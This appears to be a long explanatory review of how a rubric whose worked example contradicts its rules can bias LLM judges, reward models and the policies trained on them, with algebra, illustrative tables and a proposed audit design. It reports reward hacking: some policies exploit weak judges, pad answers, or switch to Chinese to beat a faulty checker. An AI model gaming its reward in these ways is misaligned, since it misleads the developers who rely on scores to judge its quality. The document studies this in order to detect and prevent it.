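Even a correctly scored example can move a judge's other scores closer to its own. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first noticed this while testing a financial assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers. They then gave five judges a reference answer to each question, scored from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores, but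 mostly for the better, since the judges then agreed with human graders about as well as under any other condition.

Some of those scores would probably have changed anyway. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges twice on the same prompts, at the setting that should make them most consistent. The two scores still differed 2% to 36% of the time.

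Li and colleagues also used a second model to check that each new reference answer deserved its score, so they didn't test examples that contradict the rubric. A wrongly scored answer might shift the judge's scores just as much, because a judge that drifts towards a nearby number isn't checking that number against the rules. With the Everest rubric, such a judge might give more 4s to all kinds of answers, including short ones. That's a different problem from learning that detail makes up for a false statement.

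### Too many positive examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of scores among the examples affects a judge. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. Its prompt had four examples, each marked yes or no. Ahmad and colleagues used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the examples.

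| Examples marked yes | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three positive examples made the judge far too lenient, while three negative ones didn't make it noticeably stricter. On NExT-QA, the judge with three positive examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7.

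Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to say yes, so positive examples reinforced that tendency while negative ones had to overcome it. The table gives little support for this, since the judge with balanced examples accepted fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. The result also depends on a single set of four examples, which included more questions about the timing of events than the other sets. Something else about those four examples could have caused the jump.

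If the effect is real, a company could make its judge too generous by using mostly good answers as the rubric's examples, even if every example is scored correctly. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to pick good answers as illustrations. Rao and Callison-Burch's grading toolkit avoids it by balancing the examples' labels by default.

### Do judges follow written rules without any examples?

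A judge that gives the long Everest answer a 4 may not be following the example, because judges also break rules when no example contradicts them. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), an early study by Murugadoss and colleagues, found that highly detailed scoring instructions brought judges only slightly closer to human judgments.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, each with an answer and a criterion for grading it, and had a language model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should then have reversed its verdicts, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another.

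These figures may make the judge look worse than it was, because an answer can fail two opposite criteria. An answer that doesn't mention aspirin, for example, fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". A second test avoided this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and comparing an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. But a fairly weak model wrote those answers, so some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

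Larger and newer judges are better at following a written definition that goes against the usual convention. Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on this by giving them a scale on which the lowest number meant "excellent", without changing the criteria, and converting the scores back afterwards. To allow for random variation, they subtracted each judge's agreement across the two scales from its agreement with itself on the normal one. When grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time on the normal scale and 80.8% of the time across the two scales, a gap of about 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, a gap of about 4 points.

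The gap was more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. So even good judges follow written definitions only most of the time.

### One criterion can affect another

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which others it is checking at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts judges gave when they checked each criterion in a separate prompt with those they gave when they checked all the criteria together. On health answers, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of the answers had matching verdicts on every criterion.

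The 36% mostly reflects how many criteria each answer had. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, ten of them will all stay the same about 30% of the time (0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30). The changes weren't random noise, since at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the judges repeated the same evaluation with a different random seed.

According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the criteria in a prompt affects the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a judge gives an essay several scores in one prompt, a common impression influences all of them, and that using a separate prompt for each score halved this effect. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) found that essay-scoring criteria didn't work as independent controls in 25 small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

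In the Everest rubric, the example could therefore affect more than the overall score. It shows a detailed answer scoring well, so a judge that scores accuracy and detail together might also score accuracy more leniently. The company could reduce this risk by asking the judge about false statements in a separate prompt that doesn't include the example.

### A sentence that contradicts the marking scheme

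Habibullah and colleagues encountered a contradiction between two written grading instructions, rather than between written rules and worked examples. Their exam rubric awarded points for partly completed work, but they added a short preamble telling the model to be a harsh teaching assistant and award the lowest defensible score. The preamble also included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

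A model counted as failing when its average error reached 8 points out of 35, about three times the 2.61 points by which the two human graders differed. With the preamble, 14 of 17 open models failed. Three of them gave nearly every student a zero. On the same exam, none of the closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed, although they became stricter. GPT-5.5's error, for example, rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

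The researchers then tested the preamble's sentences separately on three open models. The ban on partial credit alone made two of them stop grading. For the third, the instruction to award the lowest defensible score harmed grading more than the ban did.

Some models seemed to follow both instructions, one in the score and the other in the explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students a zero on the first question, and in 86 of those cases its explanation listed partial credit. Both human graders gave one of these students 12 out of 12. The model's explanation listed items worth 10 points, but its score was 0. A developer who trains on the scores and only reads the explanations could easily miss the mismatch.

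A conflict between the two instructions could explain the errors, but Habibullah and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis. If it were right, removing the item-by-item points breakdown from the prompt should have reduced the errors, but they grew in all five models tested. The test wasn't conclusive, because the rubric's own points table was still in the prompt.

On the second exam, the same preamble reduced the error of seven of the 17 open models. Those seven had been marking too generously, and the harsh wording happened to cancel this out. A company could add a contradictory instruction, see its judge's average error fall, and wrongly conclude that the instruction was harmless.

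Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small models on about 3,900 answers with human marks. Before this training, harsh preambles had raised one model's error by almost 20 points. Afterwards, they raised no model's error by more than 0.32 points. In effect, the models kept marking as they had been trained to, even when the prompt told them not to give partial credit.

That was a good outcome here because the human graders did give partial credit. But if the Everest company trains its judge on thousands of scored answers and later adds the cap on false statements, the new rule might hardly change the scores.

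A few examples in a prompt probably influence a judge much less than thousands in training. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that after a rubric's wording changed, adding two or four examples scored by the original standard didn't reliably restore a judge's original verdicts.

### When the rubric doesn't settle the answer

The Everest rubric doesn't state whether its rules or its example takes priority, so a judge that detects the conflict has to resolve it without guidance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gap with a benchmark called TradeoffBench. Each item is a pair of answers to a simple task, such as comparing two numbers. Five yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word.

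Often one answer is better on some criteria and the other on others. For example, both may be correct, but one is more complete and the other more concise. If the rubric doesn't state which criterion matters more, it doesn't determine a winner.

In the main test, Pan and colleagues removed the answers and gave six open models only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion. Under the prompt's rule, an answer wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer is ahead on something, the model must return "underdetermined". The prompt also prohibited inventing weights or counting which answer won more criteria.

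All six models handled every one of the 2,855 pairs with a clear winner or an exact tie correctly. But on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they often picked a winner anyway:

| Model | Picked a winner when the criteria conflicted |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 9% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 18% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81% |

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer both times, and that answer was always ahead on more criteria. These choices fit the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Many of the other choices depended on which answer came first.

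Reasoning before answering almost eliminated the problem. In a separate test, three models with reasoning turned on picked a winner in only 2 of 9,720 conflicting cases.

A judge normally has to read the answers as well, so Pan and colleagues gave the full text of 200 conflicting pairs to a stronger reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in both orders. With the strict rule in the prompt, it never picked a winner in 400 attempts. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 attempts (44%). In 119 of these, about 30% of all attempts, it didn't state why one criterion should outweigh another. The two prompts also required different output formats, which may explain some of the difference.

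A judge that picks a winner here isn't necessarily wrong. A developer collecting preference labels may want a winner for every pair, and people also choose without explaining how they weighed the considerations. But if the judge doesn't state its reason, the developer can't tell that the rubric left the decision open, or predict whether the judge will make the same trade-off next time.

The same thing could easily happen with a bad example. To give the long Everest answer a 4, a judge has to assume the example outranks the cap, and it might never state that assumption. The comparison isn't exact, because TradeoffBench leaves the winner open, while the Everest rubric has a rule that settles the score. A judge could reasonably decide there is nothing to weigh and give the answer a 2.

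### Following the rule but disagreeing about the facts

A judge can also apply a rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning models the strict rule and 23 pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Four human raters had agreed that each answer in a pair was better than the other in some way, so under the strict rule the models should never have picked a winner. GPT-6.1 Sol picked one in 16 of 45 usable replies, and the other three models did so in more than half of theirs.

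Every one of those choices followed the rule, given the model's own ratings of the answers on each criterion, but the models rated the answers differently from the people. Similarly, a judge might follow the cap on false statements but fail to detect that the claim about the Karakoram range is false. It would then give the long answer a high score without being influenced by the example.

A judge that notices the mistake may still give the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical reasoning, describes cases in which a judge named the student's main error but still gave too many points. It attributes this to judges' tendency to be lenient when a solution looks plausible or reaches the right result. So if a judge mentions the Karakoram mistake and then gives a 4, the cause might be the example or the judge's leniency.

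### A test with four versions of the rubric

To find out what the example does, a researcher would need to have the same judge score the same answers under different versions of the rubric. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose, with five judges evaluating every item under six combinations of answer order and rubric wording. For a contradictory rubric, four versions, or arms, would be enough:

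- **Rules only:** the judge gets the three written rules.
- **Example only:** the judge gets the 1-to-5 scale and the long, flawed example with its score of 4.
- **Agreement:** the judge gets the rules and the same example, now correctly scored 2.
- **Conflict:** the judge gets the rules and the example scored 4.

The prompts in the last two arms differ by a single digit, so the example's length and topic can't explain a difference between them.

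The researcher then needs new conflict items, such as long, detailed answers that each contain one false statement. People should confirm that each item deserves at most a 2 under the rules. Agreement among several LLM judges isn't enough, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

The example-following rate here is the share of these answers that get a 4. Some of them would get one even without the example, so the researcher subtracts the rate in the rules-only arm:

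effect of the example = rate in the conflict arm − rate in the rules-only arm

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Suppose a judge scores 200 conflict items in each arm.

| Arm | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Example-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 148 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 13% |
| Example only | 20 | 34 | 136 | 10 | 68% |
| Agreement | 174 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 5% |
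| Conflict | 82 | 38 | 76 | 4 | 38% |

In the conflict arm, the judge gives 38% of the items a 4, the same score as in the example. Without the example in the prompt, it still gives 13% of them a 4, perhaps because it misses some of the false statements. The example therefore raises that share by 25 percentage points.

The example-only arm tests whether the judge infers the intended lesson from the example. Here it did, giving 68% of the answers a score of 4. If it had given only 15% of them a 4, a low rate of 4s in the conflict arm wouldn't show that the judge followed the rules over the example, because it might not have inferred the lesson in the first place.

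Changing the example's printed score from the correct 2 to the wrong 4 raises the rate from 5% in the agreement arm to 38%, or 33 points. This increase is larger than the 25-point effect because, in this invented case, a correctly scored example helps the judge apply the cap.

The researcher should also look at the 3s, because they break the cap too. The conflict arm has 66 more scores over the cap than the rules-only arm: 50 more 4s and 16 more 3s.

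### Making the result more reliable

The example might make the judge more generous overall, as the positive examples seemed to do in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. To check for this, the researcher could include some short, correct answers that should get a 3. Suppose the judge gives 6% of these answers a 4 in the rules-only arm and 10% in the conflict arm (also invented numbers). Overall generosity could then account for about 4 of the 25 points, leaving about 21 for the example's lesson that detail makes up for a false statement.

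Asking the judge in a separate prompt whether each answer contains a false statement would also help. If the judge identifies the error when asked directly but gives the answer a 4 only when the bad example is present, missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for the score.

Because the same 200 answers go through every arm, the researcher can count how many individual scores changed. Suppose 58 answers got a 4 only in the conflict arm and 8 got a 4 only in the rules-only arm, for a net change of 50. The standard error of the 25-point effect is then:

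√(58 + 8 − 50²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 32 points. Running each arm twice, as Kim and colleagues did with the normal scale, would show how much the scores vary when the prompt stays the same.

Two hundred answers would still test only one rubric. A judge might follow a cap on false statements but abandon a vaguer rule about tone, or ignore one bad example but follow three. To learn how judges usually behave, the researcher would need many rubrics with different kinds of rules and numbers of bad examples. Some versions should also state that the rules take priority, since this might help as much as the explicit rule seemed to help GPT-6.1 Sol.

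A developer who only wants to audit one rubric could run the same four arms on that rubric with the judge that will use it. The developer should repeat the test whenever the judge changes, because *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

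## How does the disagreement get into a reward model?

A reward model learns from graders' labels and usually doesn't receive the rubric, so a faulty worked example can affect it only by changing which answers graders choose. The size of the effect depends on how many of those choices follow the example and which pairs of answers they involve. In a simplified case, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the effect.

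### The reward gap on a conflict pair

The company's rules rank the short Everest answer above the long, flawed one, but the worked example reverses that order. Suppose the company collects many labels on pairs like this one, and a share p of them follow the example and favor the long answer. The remaining 1 − p follow the rules and favor the short one.

Let g be the short answer's reward minus the long answer's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a grader picks the short answer is:

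P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the usual loss for training a reward model. For each label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model predicted for the grader's actual choice. Averaged over these pairs, it comes to:

loss = −(1 − p) × log(P) − p × log(1 − P)

The loss is smallest when P equals 1 − p, so that the model predicts each choice exactly as often as graders made it. Putting 1 − p in place of P in the first formula and solving for g gives:

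g = log((1 − p) / p)

| Labels that follow the example (p) | Reward gap in favor of the short, correct answer (g) |
|---|---|
| 10% | +2.20 |
| 30% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.85 |
| 90% | −2.20 |

At 30%, the short answer still gets the higher reward, but its lead is much smaller than at 10%. At 70%, the gap is the same size as at 30% but reversed, so the reward model ranks the answer that breaks the rules above the one that follows them.

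Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because the wrong labels err in the same direction on the same kind of item and so don't average out. This is called systematic label error. With p at 70%, the standard error of g falls from about 0.22 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000, which only makes the company more certain of a gap of −0.85.

For pairs, p is the example-following rate, but a rate measured on single scores can understate p. The invented judge in the previous section gave 38% of the long, flawed answers a 4, but it also gave 2% a 5 and 19% a 3. If the short answer always gets a 3 and a coin flip settles ties, the long answer wins 49.5% of the pairs, which leaves a gap of only 0.02.

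Small shifts in graders' choices also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers labels that shift with the labeler's state, gives an example using the same formula. If the share of graders choosing one answer moves from 50% to 53%, the fitted gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. That shift makes little difference for a single pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, it gives one style of answer a consistent advantage.

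### How the error spreads to other answers

A reward model doesn't store a separate gap for every pair. It predicts rewards from the features of an answer, so the labels on one kind of pair affect its predictions for others. A model with only two features is enough to show how this happens:

r = a × accuracy + b × length

Here accuracy is 1 for an answer with no false statements and 0 otherwise, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Training determines the weights a and b.

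Suppose the company has labels on two kinds of pair. In one kind, the answers are equally long but only one is accurate, and graders choose the accurate one 90% of the time. The length terms cancel, so:

a = log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197

In the other kind, a long answer with a false statement competes with a short, accurate one, and graders follow the worked example 70% of the time. The long answer's lead is b − a, so:

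b − a = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

b = 2.197 + 0.847 = 3.04

Now suppose the reward model scores two accurate answers that contain the same facts, but one is padded to twice the length. No grader in this data compared two such answers. Under the rule that length earns no credit, graders should choose each answer half the time. But the model scores the longer answer 3.04 higher, so it predicts that graders will choose it 1 / (1 + exp(−3.04)) ≈ 95% of the time.

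The length weight stays above zero even when most graders follow the rules:

| Conflict labels that follow the example | Length weight (b) | Predicted preference for the longer of two equally accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.35 | 79% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 70% | 3.04 | 95% |

Suppose graders choose the inaccurate answer in 10% of the pairs with equal lengths, but in 30% of the pairs where it is longer. In this model, only length can explain the difference. The length weight would be zero only if graders chose the inaccurate answer 10% of the time in both kinds of pair.

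### What the calculation assumes

The two-feature model assumes that the reward is a plain sum. A real reward model is a large neural network, so it could learn something narrower, such as giving only a small penalty for a false statement in a long, detailed answer, without rewarding length elsewhere. That would still break the rule about false statements, but it would distort the scores of other answers less.

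In the model, the data also contains no pairs of equally accurate answers with different lengths. Suppose the company adds as many of these pairs as there are of each existing kind, and graders split evenly on them, as the rules imply. The best-fitting weights are then 0.85 for both accuracy and length. Adding these correctly labeled pairs lowers the predicted preference for the longer of two equally accurate answers from 95% to 70%, but it also lowers the predicted preference for the more accurate of two equally long answers from 90% to 70%, because two weights can't match three patterns of labels.

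Finally, the calculation assumes plenty of labels and a perfect fit. Real training may stop earlier, which would usually leave the weights smaller.

In practice, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those graders choose, and that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It also describes a side effect like the one in the calculation. Balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between length and reward but lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, and failures more than doubled on prompts where people want the longer answer.

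*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such biases to the training data of widely used reward models. As a remedy, it tests adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is explicitly labeled as worse. This reduced the rate at which reward models and people disagreed by a modest 6.9% on average.

Neither paper started from a faulty worked example. Graders may prefer long answers regardless of the rubric, so a reward model that favors length isn't evidence that the rubric contradicts itself. Parmar and colleagues found that question-answering models did worse on items without a pattern copied from the instructions. This is a closer parallel in one respect, because the instructions helped create the pattern.

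### Random errors, shifted scales and concentrated errors

How much harm wrong labels do depends on where they fall as well as on how many there are.

Random errors are equally common in every kind of pair, whether the inaccurate answer is long or short, so they add no weight to length. Suppose graders would choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, but 20% of all labels then flip at random. The accurate answer's share of the labels falls to 74% and its reward gap over the inaccurate answer falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but it still scores higher. Random errors reverse a ranking only if they flip more than half of the labels.

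A shifted scale is milder still, since taking a point off every answer leaves each comparison unchanged.

Labeling errors concentrated on one kind of pair can reverse the ranking there even when most labels are correct. In the mix of answers described earlier, 15% of random pairs set a long, flawed answer against a short, correct one. If 70% of the labels on those pairs follow the example and every other label is right, 10.5% of all labels are wrong, and the reward model scores the short answer 0.85 below the long one. If the same number of wrong labels were spread at random over all the pairs, the model would score the short answer 2.14 above the long one.

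A faulty worked example causes the concentrated kind of error. It applies to detailed answers with one false statement and always pushes their scores up. A grader who follows it on one such answer will probably follow it on the next, and so will other graders with the same rubric. Having several people label each pair wouldn't remove the error, because when 70% of individual labels are wrong, majority votes are wrong even more often.

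### Experiments with damaged labels

Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels for one of their reward models. The labels had seven levels, from −3 (one answer is significantly worse than the other) to +3 (significantly better). In one test, they moved some labels up or down by one level. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. They then measured how often the reward model ranked the better of two answers higher on the RewardBench benchmark.

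| Labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one level made almost no difference. The score was lowest when 75% of the labels moved and highest when all of them did, so the variation is probably due to chance. Replacing labels with random ones steadily lowered accuracy, though the reward model still scored 0.757 with half of its labels replaced. When every label was random, it did little better than guessing.

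Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases, but their test gives no reason to think a reward model would withstand a faulty example. In the one-level moves they call "systematic shift noise", each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors didn't lean in either direction. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, since a +1 can become 0 or +2 but never −1. A faulty example does reverse preferences, and always in favor of the same kind of answer. They also ran the test only on their own method, which learns from the strength of each preference, and not on the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

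Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, come closer in theory. They let the chance of a wrong label, ρ(x), vary from item to item, and show that the expected training loss for an item x is:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label

When ρ(x) is high, the second part dominates and training pushes the reward model towards the wrong label. For two-way choices, this happens when ρ(x) is above 50%, which is also where the Everest gap changes sign.

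A dataset's overall error rate can't show whether ρ(x) is high for some kind of item. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool to estimate the share of suspicious labels in five public datasets, and their estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. If one kind of answer made up 2% of a dataset and 70% of its labels were wrong, those errors would add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

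Their remedy is to ignore labels that clash with those on similar answers. They tested this by flipping some of the labels (20% by default), and it reduced the reward model's mean squared error on one dataset from 0.083 to 0.063. But they set one flip rate for all positive labels and one for all negative labels, so the experiments don't clearly test errors concentrated on one kind of item.

The method could even backfire when a worked example is faulty. If 70% of the labels on long, flawed answers are wrong, the correct labels are the ones that differ from their neighbors, and the method might discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may struggle when errors resemble the systematic patterns of clean data.

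A reward model can also learn the wrong standard when most graders agree. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model's choices can approach the best ones faster when graders clearly favor the best answer. The proof assumes that the graders' preferences reflect the true reward. If 90% of graders follow the faulty example, the majority is just as clear, but the reward model learns the example's standard.

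### From the reward model to the policy

The next step is to train the policy to earn a high reward. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the theoretically best policy multiplies its original odds of writing one answer rather than another by:

exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose a model initially writes the padded version of an accurate answer 20% of the time and the concise version 80% of the time. With a length weight of 3.04 and β = 1, its odds of padding rise 21-fold, so it pads 84% of the time. With β = 0.5, it pads about 99% of the time. Real training may stop well before this point, but the calculation shows how a moderate bias in the reward can become a strong one in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the labels.

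Pan and colleagues trained policies with reward models that had learned from flipped safety labels, with and without their remedy. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the safety score of a Qwen2.5-7B policy was 0.727 without the remedy and 0.745 with it. On a second test, the scores were 0.217 and 0.268. The label errors seem to have made the policy somewhat less safe, although training lasted only 20 steps and a language model did the scoring.

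An error in the reward affects the policy only if the policy produces answers that benefit from it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty automatic checks, reports that errors a policy can't exploit behave much like random noise. For example, leaky tests for programming problems raised the reward during training without changing accuracy on new problems. Other policies adapted to a faulty check, including one that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting answers in English.

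The Everest error would be easy to exploit. Language models already write long answers and sometimes get a fact wrong, so the policy would soon produce answers that earn the undeserved reward.

*Checking the Checkers* also reports that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are rough guides, since average accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes are random or concentrated where a policy can exploit them.

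### A judge that misapplies the rubric

When rubric scores serve directly as the reward, a judge's mistakes reach the policy without passing through a reward model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that this makes grading errors more serious than in ordinary testing. Errors in scoring a fixed set of answers only make the results less accurate, whereas a systematic error during training gives the policy an incentive to produce the kinds of answers the judge overrates.

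One study trained a judge to grade answers about images, with a program checking some of its results. The judge was 95.0% accurate on ordinary answers. On deliberately bad answers, it wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time when the final answer was missing and 18.0% of the time when the answer was designed to fool it. Without the program, those error rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%, but accuracy on ordinary answers was about the same, at 95.3%, so a developer who tested only ordinary answers would have missed the difference.

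Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) followed such errors through training. Reward hacking means a policy raises its reward without giving better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models applied the same criteria to the policy's answers, but its scores were not used in training.

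Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started marking as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Stronger judge, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, more and more of the policy's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, that policy improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Two larger policies exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

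The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. With the Everest rubric, a judge might mark "covers the main point and contains no false statement" as met because the answer gives the right height.

These results depend on the panel, which isn't always right either. It agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

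### A rubric that rewards the wrong thing

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

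Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91 on the same kind of scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and less than 9% was on checking that statements were true or unwanted content was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance taught the policy to add material regardless of whether it was correct. But they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so their evidence for this cause is only a correlation.

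*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes the explanation and attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. In a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the most important advice by meeting easier criteria. After training, a policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

To test this, the researchers changed only how the judge combined the criteria, not their wording. They measured coverage, the kind of rubric score that training was meant to raise, and appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training.

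| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Both ways of replacing the sum recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness or slightly more. Shorter answers recovered almost none, so length doesn't seem to be the main cause. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but only because the policy nearly stopped learning.

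The researchers changed one thing at a time and averaged over three training runs, so their results are stronger evidence of a cause than the correlation in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. But most of the loss remained even with the best combination. Missing penalties could explain part of what remained, since unrequested material still earned points. In science, regrouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while a method that did both recovered 7.5. Both explanations are probably partly right.

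The dispute matters for the Everest rubric because no other merit is meant to outweigh its cap on false statements. In the worked example, detail outweighs a false statement. A judge that follows the example turns the cap into an ordinary deduction, which the policy can offset by adding more facts, some of which may also be false.

Such a judge misapplies the rules by following the rubric's own example, so Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with a panel might miss the error. If the panel receives the same rubric and follows the same example, it will agree with the training judge. A stronger judge would help only if it gave the rules priority over the example.

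### Which steps have researchers measured?

Nobody seems to have traced the effect of a contradictory worked example through to a trained policy. The evidence is strongest for the later steps, where Mahmoud and colleagues measured how judges' errors carry over into policies, and Pan and colleagues did the same for flipped labels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to the Everest case, because it adds known biases to a judge's rewards and finds the training step at which the policy begins to exploit them. A bias from a worked example could be studied the same way.

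Measurements show that reward models learn length preferences from their labels. But the 95% preference for longer answers is calculated from invented label shares, and a real reward model might learn a narrower exception.

The first step, from the example to the labels, is mostly inferred from essay marking, simple laboratory tasks and prompts that weren't about grading. As a result, p is unknown, and the later effects depend heavily on it. In the two-feature model, the reward for length disappears when p is 10%, but the ranking of the two Everest answers reverses only when p is above 50%. A company could therefore see that its reward model still ranks the short, correct answer first and not notice that the model has also begun to reward padding.

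## How can a rubric be checked before its labels are used for training?

A faulty worked example is easiest to fix before anyone labels answers with the rubric. Once the company has paid for thousands of labels and trained a reward model on them, nothing in the model shows that it scores long answers higher because of one badly scored example. A rubric audit therefore examines the rubric before training. Many of the possible checks take little work, but apparently nobody has tested them on a rubric whose examples contradict its rules.

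### Why agreement between graders is a weak alarm

The company may already measure how often two graders give the same verdict. A contradictory rubric may cause very little disagreement between them, though the company might expect a lot.

Suppose 90% of answers are ordinary, and two graders agree on 90% of those. The other 10% are conflict items, and each grader has a 70% chance of following the worked example and a 30% chance of following the rules. Two graders agree on a conflict item if both follow the example or both follow the rules:

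0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Overall agreement is then:

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.58 ≈ 0.87

Agreement falls from 90% to about 87%, a drop the company could easily blame on a few careless labelers. The table shows the same calculation for other example-following rates.

| Example-following rate | Agreement on conflict items | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 30% | 58% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
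| 70% | 58% | 87% |
| 90% | 82% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% |

Graders agree with each other as often when 30% of them follow the example as when 70% do, although most labels on conflict items are right in the first case and wrong in the second. If all of them follow the example, agreement is slightly higher than it would be with no conflict items.

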